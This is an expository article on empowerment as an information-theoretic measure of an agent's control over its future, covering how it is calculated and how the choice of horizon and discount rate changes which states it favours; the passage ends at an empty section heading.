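# Empowerment as a measure of an agent's control over the future, and the problem of its horizon and discount rate

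## What is empowerment, and what was it meant to measure?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. The agent can be a bacterium, a robot or a marker in a simulated maze, since the definition requires only actions, sensing and a world that connects them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, and gave the same definition that year in a companion paper, *Empowerment*. The standard statement is a later survey chapter, also titled *Empowerment*.

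Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin their chapter *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and without first comparing how their lives might turn out with and without one. People judge just as quickly that it is better to be rich than poor, or free than in prison. Salge and colleagues think these judgements are all about preparedness. In their view, it is good to have options, other things being equal, even before one knows what they will be for. Empowerment is their attempt to quantify this preparedness.

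The number of actions available to an agent is an obvious but flawed measure of its control. Some board games have a similar measure, such as "mobility" in Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player and which players do well to increase. Klyubin and colleagues saw two faults in a plain count. It ignores that several actions can lead to the same result, and that the result of a single action can vary. An agent with a hundred actions that all end in the same perceived outcome has no control. Klyubin and colleagues needed a count that merges actions with the same effect and gives less weight to actions with unreliable effects. They found it in information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for messages sent over noisy lines.

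### The loop from action to sensor

At each time step, the agent receives a sensor state, which is whatever it can observe of the world at that moment, and takes an action. The action and the world's current condition together determine the world's next condition, possibly with some randomness, and that condition determines the next sensor state. The agent can affect the world only through its actions and learn about it only through its sensors.

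An agent's influence therefore counts toward its empowerment only if the agent can perceive the effect. Klyubin and colleagues describe a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron in the patient's own brain fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, even indirectly, he will never know that he has this control, and it adds nothing to his empowerment. States of the world that look the same to the agent count as one, so empowerment also depends on the choice of sensor. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are one outcome if the sensor registers only which page is open, but two if it also registers the hands.

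### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Take a switch with four positions, wired to a lamp that glows in a different colour for each. An observer sees the lamp and not the switch. If somebody sets the switch at random, with probability 1/4 for each position, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the colour: it takes two yes-or-no questions to single out one of four equally likely possibilities. The general formula for this uncertainty, called entropy, is

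H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

or, read aloud, "the entropy of Y is minus the sum, over every value y, of the probability of y times its base-2 logarithm". Here each colour contributes 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, and the four contributions add up to 2.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. With X as the switch and Y as the lamp, nothing remains, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the lamp is broken and always dark, there is no uncertainty to remove, and the result is 0 − 0 = 0. If a third lamp changes colour at random, its colour varies but the switch doesn't control it, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0.

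These figures depend on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. Somebody who sets it to one favourite position 70% of the time, and to each of the others 10% of the time, sends only about 1.36 bits through the working lamp. Somebody who never moves it sends none. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit by taking the best case:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

The capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities p(x) can achieve. For the working lamp, equal probabilities are best and give a capacity of 2 bits. The capacity is still 2 bits if the person who controls the switch never uses it. For the dark lamp and the random lamp, the capacity is 0.

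### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its own later sensor states. The sender and the receiver are the same agent at two different times. In the one-step case,

E = max over p(aₜ) of I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

Aₜ is the action at time t, Sₜ₊₁ is the sensor state one step later, and p(aₜ) gives the probability that the agent picks each possible action. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between the action and the next sensor state that any choice of these probabilities can produce.

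A single step is often too short to show what an agent can do, so the usual form takes a whole sequence of n actions as the input and reads the sensor once, at the end:

Eₙ = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The number n is the horizon, and Eₙ is n-step empowerment. The maximum is now taken over the probabilities of entire action sequences. An agent with five actions and a horizon of 3 has 125 possible sequences, and the calculation treats each as a single action. In this form, each sequence is an open-loop plan, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out without adjusting it to what it senses along the way. The calculation uses only the final sensor state. Klyubin and colleagues noticed that the information an agent puts into the world might come back "smeared" over several moments, but they chose the single final reading for simplicity. In their companion paper,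 they said that the whole sequence of sensor states could be used instead.

An agent's options also depend on where it stands. Writing A for the action sequence, S for the final sensor state and r for the present state of the world, state-dependent empowerment is

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the form that lets one compare places, since it gives every state its own number.

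Calculating empowerment separately for each state can give a very different result. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, but in half of all houses the wiring is reversed, so that "up" turns the lamp off. For someone who can't tell which kind of house he is in, the lamp is lit half the time whichever way he sets the switch, so the channel from switch to lamp has a capacity of 0. Within either kind of house, the switch controls the lamp perfectly and empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues point out that, in general, empowerment calculated without regard to the state is never larger than the average of the state-dependent values, and can be zero even when that average is not.

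### What an agent could do and what it does

The maximum in each formula ranges over everything the agent could do, including things it never would. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of body, sensors and actuators that remains. They then generate the actions from a random source that is independent of the rest of the system.

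This makes the actions free interventions, which a measure of control requires. Imagine a man who takes an umbrella whenever the barometer falls. His records would show a strong association between carrying the umbrella and seeing rain an hour later, so anyone who measured control by the mutual information in those records would conclude that he has some influence over the weather. If he flips a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, the association disappears. When the actions are independent of everything that came before, any information the sensor reading carries about them must result from their effect on the sensor.

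The action probabilities that achieve the maximum describe how an agent would behave if it wanted its sensor to reveal as much as possible about what it had done. They are not a recommendation, and an agent that uses empowerment as a motive instead heads for states where empowerment is high. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, therefore use the maximising distribution to score a state and make no claim about what anyone will do there.

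Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish between potential and effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the most information that the agent could send from a state, and effective empowerment is the information that a given set of behaviours does send. A hiker on a summit with trails on every side has high potential empowerment even while she sits eating lunch. *Active Inference* (2026) takes a similar example from Polani, about football. A player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal his wish to score leaves him one option, so his actual empowerment shrinks. The original definition describes potential empowerment, and "empowerment" without a qualifier means the same.

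An agent can also be wrong about how much control it has. Empowerment depends on the probabilities that link actions to sensor states. Using the true probabilities gives what *Active Inference* calls objective empowerment, while using the agent's beliefs about them gives subjective empowerment, which may be too high or too low.

### Local, universal and independent of any task

Klyubin and colleagues wanted something that could guide an animal during its lifetime. Natural selection gives sparse feedback, and a single mistake may be fatal, so they supposed that organisms might have some general sense of which situations are good to be in. Salge and colleagues list three properties that such a guide should have and claim that empowerment has them.

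Empowerment is local, because an agent can compute it from the dynamics of its surroundings without knowing the whole world. It is universal, because the same formula applies to sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, and still applies if the agent's body changes. It is also independent of any task, because the formula includes no goal or reward.

Each property has a limitation. A local measure misses anything the agent cannot affect within n actions. A universal measure has no standard for which differences at the sensor are worth making. Klyubin and colleagues observe that if an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Salge and colleagues qualify the claim that empowerment is independent of any task with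 an exception for "minor niche-dependent parameters". The horizon is one of the parameters that the formula leaves open, and it is probably not minor.

Empowerment is meant to be a proxy for preparedness, which is in turn a proxy for fitness. For a dead agent every action has the same effect, so its empowerment is 0, and an agent that seeks high empowerment will avoid dying without being told to. Salge and colleagues say that neither their chapter nor the other work on empowerment settles whether organisms behave as if they were maximising it. That empowerment helps with goals that arrive later is also a hypothesis.

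### Policies, rewards and the discount rate

There is an older way to describe an agent that looks ahead, and it does use goals. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, starts from a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from what the agent has observed, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which says how good it is to be there. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use this standard apparatus and define the value of a policy as the expected total of

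R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s₀) is the reward in the starting state, R(s₁) the reward one step later, and so on. The Greek letter gamma, γ, is the discount rate (many papers say "discount factor"), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.90 now to an agent with γ = 0.99, about 0.35 with γ = 0.9, and less than 0.001 with γ = 0.5. An agent with γ near 1 is patient.

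Changing only the discount rate can reverse an agent's choice. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), going left gives a reward of 10 immediately, while going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Left is worth 10 at any discount rate γ, and right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. Of these three rates, the agent goes right only at 0.5. At 0.2 it goes left because it discounts the 50 heavily, and at 0.9 it goes left because it counts the later loss almost at full weight.

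Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance that the process ends, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) illustrates with a robot that can break down. If the process ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, the expected undiscounted reward up to the breakdown equals the discounted sum. Such a process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses this average as the order of magnitude of the agent's effective horizon, which gives 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9, and 100 for γ = 0.99. This horizon is approximate, since at γ = 0.9 about a third of the total weight still falls after the first ten steps. By contrast, the n in n-step empowerment is the exact step at which the sensor is read.

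The definition of n-step empowerment has no discount rate γ, and it doesn't determine n. Klyubin and colleagues describe n as the measure's foresight, and they and later researchers have had to choose it case by case. The early experiments used 5 steps for a world with a box to push, 4 for the evolution of sensors, 10 for a pole balanced on a cart, and 1, 2, 5 and 10 in turn for the same maze. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers also disagree about whether the input is the next action, a sequence of actions or a choice among policies, and about how to pick the future state that serves as the output. The choice of n influences what an agent does because, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out, an agent that maximises empowerment over a short horizon will generally act differently from one that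 does so over a long horizon.

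## How is empowerment calculated, and when is it only a count of reachable states?

Calculating a channel capacity means searching over all possible input probabilities. In a deterministic world this search is unnecessary, because the capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. When outcomes are noisy, the calculation requires an iterative algorithm, and the number of possible action sequences grows so fast with their length that researchers often use approximations.

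### A world without chance

Suppose that every action sequence leads to exactly one sensor state. Anyone who knows the sequence then knows the outcome, so H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information loses its second term:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A) = H(S)

Empowerment is therefore the largest entropy that the agent can give to its own final sensor reading. Entropy is greatest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this. It picks one sequence for each reachable sensor state, drops the duplicates, and chooses among the remaining sequences with equal probability. If there are K reachable sensor states, each then has probability 1/K, and

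E = −Σ (1/K) log₂(1/K) = log₂ K

Salge and colleagues give this derivation in their survey chapter. A sensor state counts as reachable if at least one available action sequence leads to it with a probability above 0. (The chapter prints "≥ 0", an error that would include every state.) Taking the logarithm changes the scale but not the ranking, so the state with the highest empowerment is the one with the most reachable outcomes. Doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit.

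The result requires a fully specified starting context as well as fixed rules. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves it only when that context includes any hidden facts that affect the outcome. Someone who doesn't know whether his lamp is wired in reverse, for example, would count two outcomes and get 1 bit, when the correct answer is 0.

Klyubin and colleagues applied the count to a maze of 10 × 10 cells with walls between some of them. The agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Its sensor reports its position. Over five steps there are 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but they lead to only 11 different cells from the worst starting cells and 46 from the best. Empowerment therefore ranges from log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits to log₂ 46 ≈ 5.52 bits. On an infinite grid without walls, the agent could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n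 steps, which is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, for n = 5.

Small changes to the set of actions can change the count. If the agent on the open grid couldn't stay put, it would always finish five moves at an odd distance from its start, and only 36 of the 61 cells would remain. The count also gives every reachable cell the same weight, even though 221 of the 3,125 sequences on the open grid end where they began and only one ends five cells due east.

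### Counting what the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell of the infinite grid and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor registered the box's position as well as the agent's. They calculated 5-step empowerment for the cells around the box.

| | Box fixed in place | Box can be pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
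| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

If the box is fixed, an agent standing right beside it loses three of its 61 cells. One is the cell the box occupies, and the other two are farther along the same line, now more than five steps away. That leaves 58 cells, or 5.86 bits. Sensing the box makes no difference, since the agent can't move it.

A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment, because two routes to the same cell now count as two outcomes if they leave the box in different places. At the highest value, 7.79 bits, the agent can bring about roughly 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the extra empowerment disappears, and empowerment is the same at every cell, as it is without a box. The agent's actions can still leave the world in just as many different states, but its sensor can't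 distinguish states that differ only in the box's position. The K in the formula is therefore a number of sensor states.

### What a count leaves out

A count of reachable states doesn't measure how good those states are, so an agent can get high empowerment from what Csaky calls a "settable distractor". Ten switches connected only to ten indicator lights give it 10 bits, while a valve that controls whether a town floods gives it 1 bit.

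A count also doesn't depend on how different the outcomes are or how soon the agent can reach them. Two neighbouring cells of the maze add as much as two cells at opposite ends. Some of the 46 cells the agent can reach in the best part of the maze are one step away and others take all five, but each adds the same amount. If the agent could jump to any of 46 cells on the first step and then had to stay there, its 5-step empowerment would still be 5.52 bits.

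Finally, the count includes outcomes that the agent could never undo. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) simulated agents that could dig in a small world made of blocks. One agent couldn't climb, so digging would have trapped it in a hole with fewer options. It usually stayed on the surface for that reason, but the places it could reach by digging still counted toward its empowerment.

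### Noise

When actions have uncertain results, counting reachable states can rank situations incorrectly. In one situation, an agent has two actions, and each always produces its own outcome. In another, the agent has three actions, each intended to produce a different outcome, but each action produces its intended outcome only 80% of the time and each of the other two outcomes 10% of the time.

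A count prefers the second situation, three to two. The first is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the second, the symmetry of the three actions makes equal probabilities the best choice, and the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The uncertainty that remains after the agent has chosen its action is

H(S|A) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.92 bits

which leaves about 0.66 bits. Two reliable outcomes therefore give the agent more control than three unreliable ones. The three become worth more than the two only when each action works about 90% of the time.

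*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) informally describes empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states an agent can bring about. The effective number is 2 raised to the empowerment in bits, which gives 2 for the reliable pair and about 1.6 for the unreliable three. It equals the number of reachable states only if each of those states can be produced with certainty by some action.

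Jung and colleagues calculated 3-step empowerment for a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi has six actions and a 20% chance of moving at random. Across its 500 possible states, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or from 4.7 to 15.6 effective states. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. As in the maze, empowerment is low in the corners and high in the centre. Although the calculation didn't specify that picking up passengers was the task, empowerment is also high at a waiting passenger's location and in cells up to two steps away, because from there the taxi can pick up the passenger within three steps, a change it can't make from farther away.

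### The Blahut–Arimoto iteration

With noise, the best action probabilities are usually not obvious. The standard way to find them is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It needs the probability p(s|a) of every sensor state s for every action sequence a, and proceeds as follows.

1. Give every sequence the same probability p(a). Other starting values also work if none of them is 0, since the algorithm only multiplies and can't revive a sequence that starts at 0.
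2. Work out how likely each sensor state is overall: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summed over the sequences.
3. For each sequence, calculate how far its outcomes differ from this overall mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln[p(s|a)/q(s)], summed over the sensor states.
4. Multiply each p(a) by exp(d(a)), then divide all the results by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Recalculate q and d with the new probabilities. The estimate of empowerment is Σ p(a) d(a), in nats. Repeat from step 4 until the estimate stops changing, and divide by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to get bits.

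The algorithm shifts probability toward sequences whose outcomes are distinctive. For example, an agent might have three actions, where the first always produces a red light, the second always produces a green one, and the third produces either colour at random. At the start each action has probability 1/3, and red and green are equally likely overall. The first two actions have d = ln 2, and the third has d = 0 because its outcomes match the overall mixture. The first estimate is 0.67 bits. Step 4 multiplies the first two probabilities by 2 and the third by 1. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the estimate is 0.80 bits. The next two rounds give 0.89 and 0.94 bits. The estimate approaches 1 bit as the third action's probability approaches zero.

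The logarithm in step 3 has to be natural because step 4 undoes it with exp. The chapter by Salge and colleagues uses base-2 logarithms by convention but uses exp in the update. A reader who combined the two would multiply by 2.72 in this example instead of by 2.

In a deterministic world, the algorithm recovers the count of reachable sensor states. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. A single update then divides each sequence's probability by the overall probability of its outcome, which makes every reachable sensor state equally likely. A program that stops when the estimate settles therefore needs only a few updates. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports that 3 or 4 were typically enough for a deterministic grid of four rooms.

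### How the cost grows

The obstacle is usually the number of sequences rather than the number of rounds, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over 5 steps and about 9.8 million over 10. The open grid has only 221 cells within 10 steps, so nearly all of this work goes into reaching the same cells again.

In a deterministic world, a program can avoid this repetition by listing the states reachable in one step, expanding that list by another step, and merging duplicates as it goes. In the 10 × 10 maze, the list never has more than 100 entries. Merging helps much less in a world with a vast number of states, such as one with movable blocks. It mostly fails in a noisy world, because two action sequences can lead to the same outcome with different probabilities, and Blahut–Arimoto requires those probabilities for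 each sequence separately. An exact calculation of this kind in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) lists every action sequence and computes its distribution of outcomes in advance, so the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the horizon.

*Impoverished empowerment*, which Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2011, examines fewer action sequences by discarding most of them early. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the program examines all sequences of a short length, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and repeats the process from the places where those few end. With five actions, blocks of five steps and ten sequences kept, a 10-step calculation examines 3,125 + 10 × 3,125 = 34,375 sequences instead of 9.8 million. A little noise improves the selection. Without it, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells are as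 good as two that end far apart. Noise makes neighbouring endpoints harder to distinguish, so the program favours sequences whose endpoints are spread out. The program may, however, discard a sequence that contributed little after five steps but led somewhere valuable.

Sampling is even simpler. For the block worlds, Salge and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps, out of about 15 quadrillion possible with 12 actions, counted the distinct final positions, and took the logarithm. The estimate is too low when some outcomes are hard to find by chance. If random sequences reach ten outcomes equally often, 100 samples will almost certainly find all ten. If 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% lead to each of the other nine, 100 samples find between six and seven outcomes on average, according to a formula that Salge and colleagues derive. Outcomes at the edge of the horizon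 are often hard to find because few sequences lead that far. Sampling therefore gives nearby effects more weight than distant ones, a weighting that is not part of the definition of empowerment. Salge and colleagues noticed this side effect and thought it attractive.

Random sampling can also go badly wrong. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) placed an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing took one specific sequence of four steps. There are about 62 billion possible sequences over a horizon of 10 steps, and random sampling found so few that crossed the bridge that the agent set off toward it in only 2% of runs. Tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, concentrates its samples on opening moves that have already led to new states. With several refinements,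 it raised the figure to 52% using the same number of samples.

### Continuous worlds

A robot arm can take any angle, and its sensors return real numbers. Without noise, the agent could encode a message of unlimited length in the digits of a single number, so its empowerment would be infinite. In a noiseless simulation with a finite list of actions, every sequence would typically end in a slightly different state, so every state would get the same maximum value. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to deterministic simulations. The amount of noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different, a threshold that isn't needed when counting discrete states.

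Dividing the continuous range into bins avoids the infinity but can create false differences between positions. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 to the left or right, and the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 both moves round to 1, so the agent seems to have no control, while from 1.5 they round to 1 and 2, so it seems to have 1 bit. Jung and colleagues keep the continuous values and estimate the sums in Blahut–Arimoto from random samples of each sequence's outcomes. This is slow, and Salge and colleagues judge it infeasible for robots because all the published applications had to run off-line.

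A faster method treats the link between actions and sensors as approximately linear, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. The problem then splits into several independent channels, each with a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + gP), where g is the channel's strength relative to its noise and P is the power the agent puts into it. The total power is limited, since otherwise the agent could drown out any noise. A procedure called water-filling divides the power among the channels, starting with the strongest and adding weaker ones as the returns diminish. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version that makes the linear approximation around the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. The paper's own version uses the path the agent is planning to take.

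The power limit is a new free parameter, and it can reverse the ranking of states. Suppose one state offers a single channel with g = 16 and another offers two channels with g = 4 each. With P = 1, the first state has 2.0 bits of empowerment and the second has 1.6. With P = 10, the first has 3.7 bits and the second has 4.4. Salge and colleagues report such a reversal for a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the pendulum swung up and balanced, but with a strong one it stayed hanging down, because empowerment had become high there too.

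Variational methods replace the exact calculation with a trained guesser. The guesser sees where the agent started and where it ended up, and gives a probability q(a|s, r) for each action sequence that could have connected the two. Whatever the guesser does,

I(A; S | r) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a|s, r) − log₂ p(a)]

where the average is over the agent's actions and their outcomes. Training improves the guesser and the action probabilities together, which pushes the right-hand side up toward the true maximum. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) gives the condition for equality: the guesser must match the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome. Blahut–Arimoto turns out to be the special case in which it does so in every round, according to a derivation in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

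A poor guesser underestimates an agent's empowerment. For the switch with four positions and a working lamp, the true value is 2 bits, but a guesser that assigns 70% to the right position and 10% to each of the others gives 1.49 bits. This makes comparisons between states unreliable, because a state can score low either because the agent has little control there or because the guesser was trained little on that state. Methods that estimate empowerment from learned skills have the same weakness.

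All these methods let researchers apply empowerment to more problems. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, wrote that brute-force computation had until then confined it to small sets of discrete states. But the computation required often still determines the horizon. Salge and colleagues used 4 steps in their main test of tree search because they could still calculate the exact answer at that length for comparison. The linear approximation becomes less accurate when researchers use longer time steps to look further ahead. A horizon chosen for these reasons depends on the computer and the method rather than on how far ahead the agent's control matters.

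## Why does the result depend on how far ahead one looks?

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the horizon, and that choice can determine which of two states has more empowerment. For example, suppose an agent with sixteen buttons can start at either a near fork or in a long corridor. At the fork, the buttons are divided into four groups of four, and pressing any button takes the agent in one step to that group's room, where it stays permanently. In the corridor, the first two presses move the agent forward, whichever buttons it chooses. The third press takes it to one of sixteen rooms, one for each button, where it also stays permanently.

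Both places are deterministic, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions the agent could be in after n steps. From the near fork that number is 4 at every horizon, which gives 2 bits. From the long corridor it is 1 after one or two steps, which gives 0 bits, and 16 from the third step on, which gives 4 bits. An agent that seeks high empowerment and has to enter one of the two, with no way back, will choose the near fork if n is 1 or 2 and the long corridor if n is 3 or more.

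The definition of empowerment includes nothing about the agent that determines the right n. A school-leaver who can enter one of four trades today, or take a two-year course and then choose among sixteen, would want to know how long he can wait, but the formula has no term for that. Even a long fixed horizon can miss later options. For any n, an agent in a corridor that leads to a million rooms has 0 bits of empowerment if its first choice comes one step beyond the horizon.

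### How researchers pick a number

*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Hertfordshire, lists the horizon, n, among the problems with empowerment. According to the theory, an agent's body should help to indicate which states it prefers, but an n set from outside can also influence those preferences. Anthony thinks the right n is hard to know in advance, even with knowledge of the body and of how the world works. He suspects that organisms have a natural horizon that comes with their cognitive abilities and has to change with what they are doing. If the right horizon changes with the task, empowerment is less independent of tasks than its inventors hoped, because somebody has to know the task to set n.

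In practice, researchers choose the horizon by trial and error. Jung and colleagues "informally determined" the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each of their experiments. This is a sensible way to get a simulated pendulum to balance, but the results are weaker evidence that empowerment picks out good states without any information about what is good, because the experimenters used their knowledge of the desired effect to set n.

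The empowerment value also depends on how finely the simulation divides time. Looking half a second ahead takes 5 steps of a tenth of a second, or 50 steps of a hundredth. The two calculations can disagree because shorter steps let the agent change its action ten times as often, which gives it far more action sequences to choose from. Jung and colleagues warn that the horizon, the step length and the amount of added noise all depend on one another, so researchers have to choose them anew for each problem.

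### Too near and too far

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in their 10 × 10 maze at four horizons. The table gives the lowest and highest values at each, with the number of reachable cells in brackets. The last row is a case from Salge and colleagues' survey chapter.

| Horizon | Worst cell | Best cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 1.32 bits |
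| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) | 2.12 bits |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) | 2.06 bits |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) | 1.91 bits |
| 100 steps | 6.64 bits (100 cells) | 6.64 bits (100 cells) | 0 bits |

At a horizon of one step, only the walls right next to the agent affect its empowerment. Salge and colleagues observe that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away would generally have the same empowerment as one in an open field. From the middle of a 3 × 3 room, the agent can reach five cells in one step, the same as in the field. At a horizon of five steps, it can reach 9 cells in the room and 61 in the field, or 3.17 bits against 5.93. One-step empowerment therefore doesn't distinguish the room from the field, although the measure was meant to explain, among other judgements, the preference for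 freedom over prison.

A horizon of 100 steps, by contrast, is too long for a maze of 100 connected cells. The shortest route between any two cells takes at most 99 steps, and the agent can stand still for any spare steps. It can therefore reach every cell from every other, so every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. In this flat landscape, the measure cannot rank the states and gives the agent no reason to move in any direction. The table suggests that the differences disappear because the best cells run out of new cells to reach sooner. Between 2 and 10 steps, they already gain less empowerment than the worst cells.

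Anthony calls the failure at short horizons "blindness" and the failure at long ones "boredom". More recently, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) also found the second problem in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They mapped empowerment in a small grid world at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was mostly uniform. They call this a fundamental limitation of long horizons and propose a discounted sum over many horizons instead.

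Faster computation would not help here. The method in *Impoverished Empowerment*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, can extend the horizon drastically but doesn't determine where to stop. Anthony points out in his thesis that boredom would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power.

A sensor that registers too much can also make empowerment the same everywhere. Suppose the agent in the maze senses its position and every action it has taken. Each of the 3,125 five-step action sequences then produces a different sensor state, so empowerment is log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.6 bits in every cell. Even an agent with walls on all four sides would have 11.6 bits, although it could not leave its cell.

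Salge and colleagues give a general reason for both cases. Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of sensor states. If one of these numbers is much larger than the other, empowerment may equal the lower bound of the two in every state. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". All-knowing and all-powerful agents find no structure in the world that matters to them, so, like the gods who intervened in the Trojan War, they have to act through avatars with limited knowledge and power. Empowerment can therefore guide behaviour only if the agent's actions and sensing have limits. Salge and colleagues described how to choose suitable limits as an open research question.

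The flat landscape is correct, because the starting point in the maze makes no difference to an agent that cares only about where it could be in 100 steps. Where it starts matters if it may need to be somewhere sooner, but a single long horizon leaves out how soon the agent could reach each place.

### Letting the horizon grow without limit

Letting n grow without bound doesn't always avoid an arbitrary choice of n, because in some worlds empowerment doesn't approach any value. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it must move to either a left room or a right room, and every action in either room takes it back to the hall. After one step it could be in either room, so the hall's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it is back in the hall whatever it did, so the two-step empowerment is 0 bits. The hall's empowerment continues to alternate as n grows, with 1 bit at every odd horizon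 and 0 bits at every even one.

The ranking of the states also reverses with each additional step, however long the horizon. An agent in the left room is certain to be in the hall after one step, so its empowerment is 0 bits. After two steps it could be in either room, which gives 1 bit. The hall therefore has more empowerment than the rooms at odd horizons and less at even ones.

Turner and colleagues draw a small world of this kind in an appendix, as one of several objections to empowerment. The value there also depends on whether n is even, so it does not converge as n grows.

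This objection has a partial answer if the agent can always wait without anything in the world changing. Any state it can reach in n steps, it can then also reach in n + 1, by doing the same things and then waiting. The set of reachable states therefore never shrinks as the horizon gets longer. In a finite world the set eventually stops growing, and from then on empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can ever reach. But if a ball is rolling away while the agent waits, the agent may no longer be able to bring about at step n + 1 what it could at step n.

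Even where a limit exists, it may be useless, because if every state can lead to every other, as in the maze, the limit is the same for all of them. A small change to the back-and-forth world replaces a ranking that never settles with this problem. Suppose the agent may now wait in the left room, but nowhere else. The alternation stops, and from the fourth step on the agent could be in any of the three places, wherever it began. The hall and both rooms then have the same empowerment, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so it no longer ranks them.

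The limit can distinguish states only if some moves are irreversible. Suppose the maze has a one-way door through which the agent can enter a section of 20 cells but never leave it. In the limit, each of the 80 cells outside has 6.64 bits, because the agent can still reach all 100 cells from there, while each of the 20 cells inside has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. This difference is useful for identifying traps. But the limit ignores how long the agent must wait to reach a state. The near fork, with four rooms one step away, has 2 bits in the limit, so it ranks below a corridor a million steps long with five rooms at the end, which has 2.32.

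### What a short horizon can reveal

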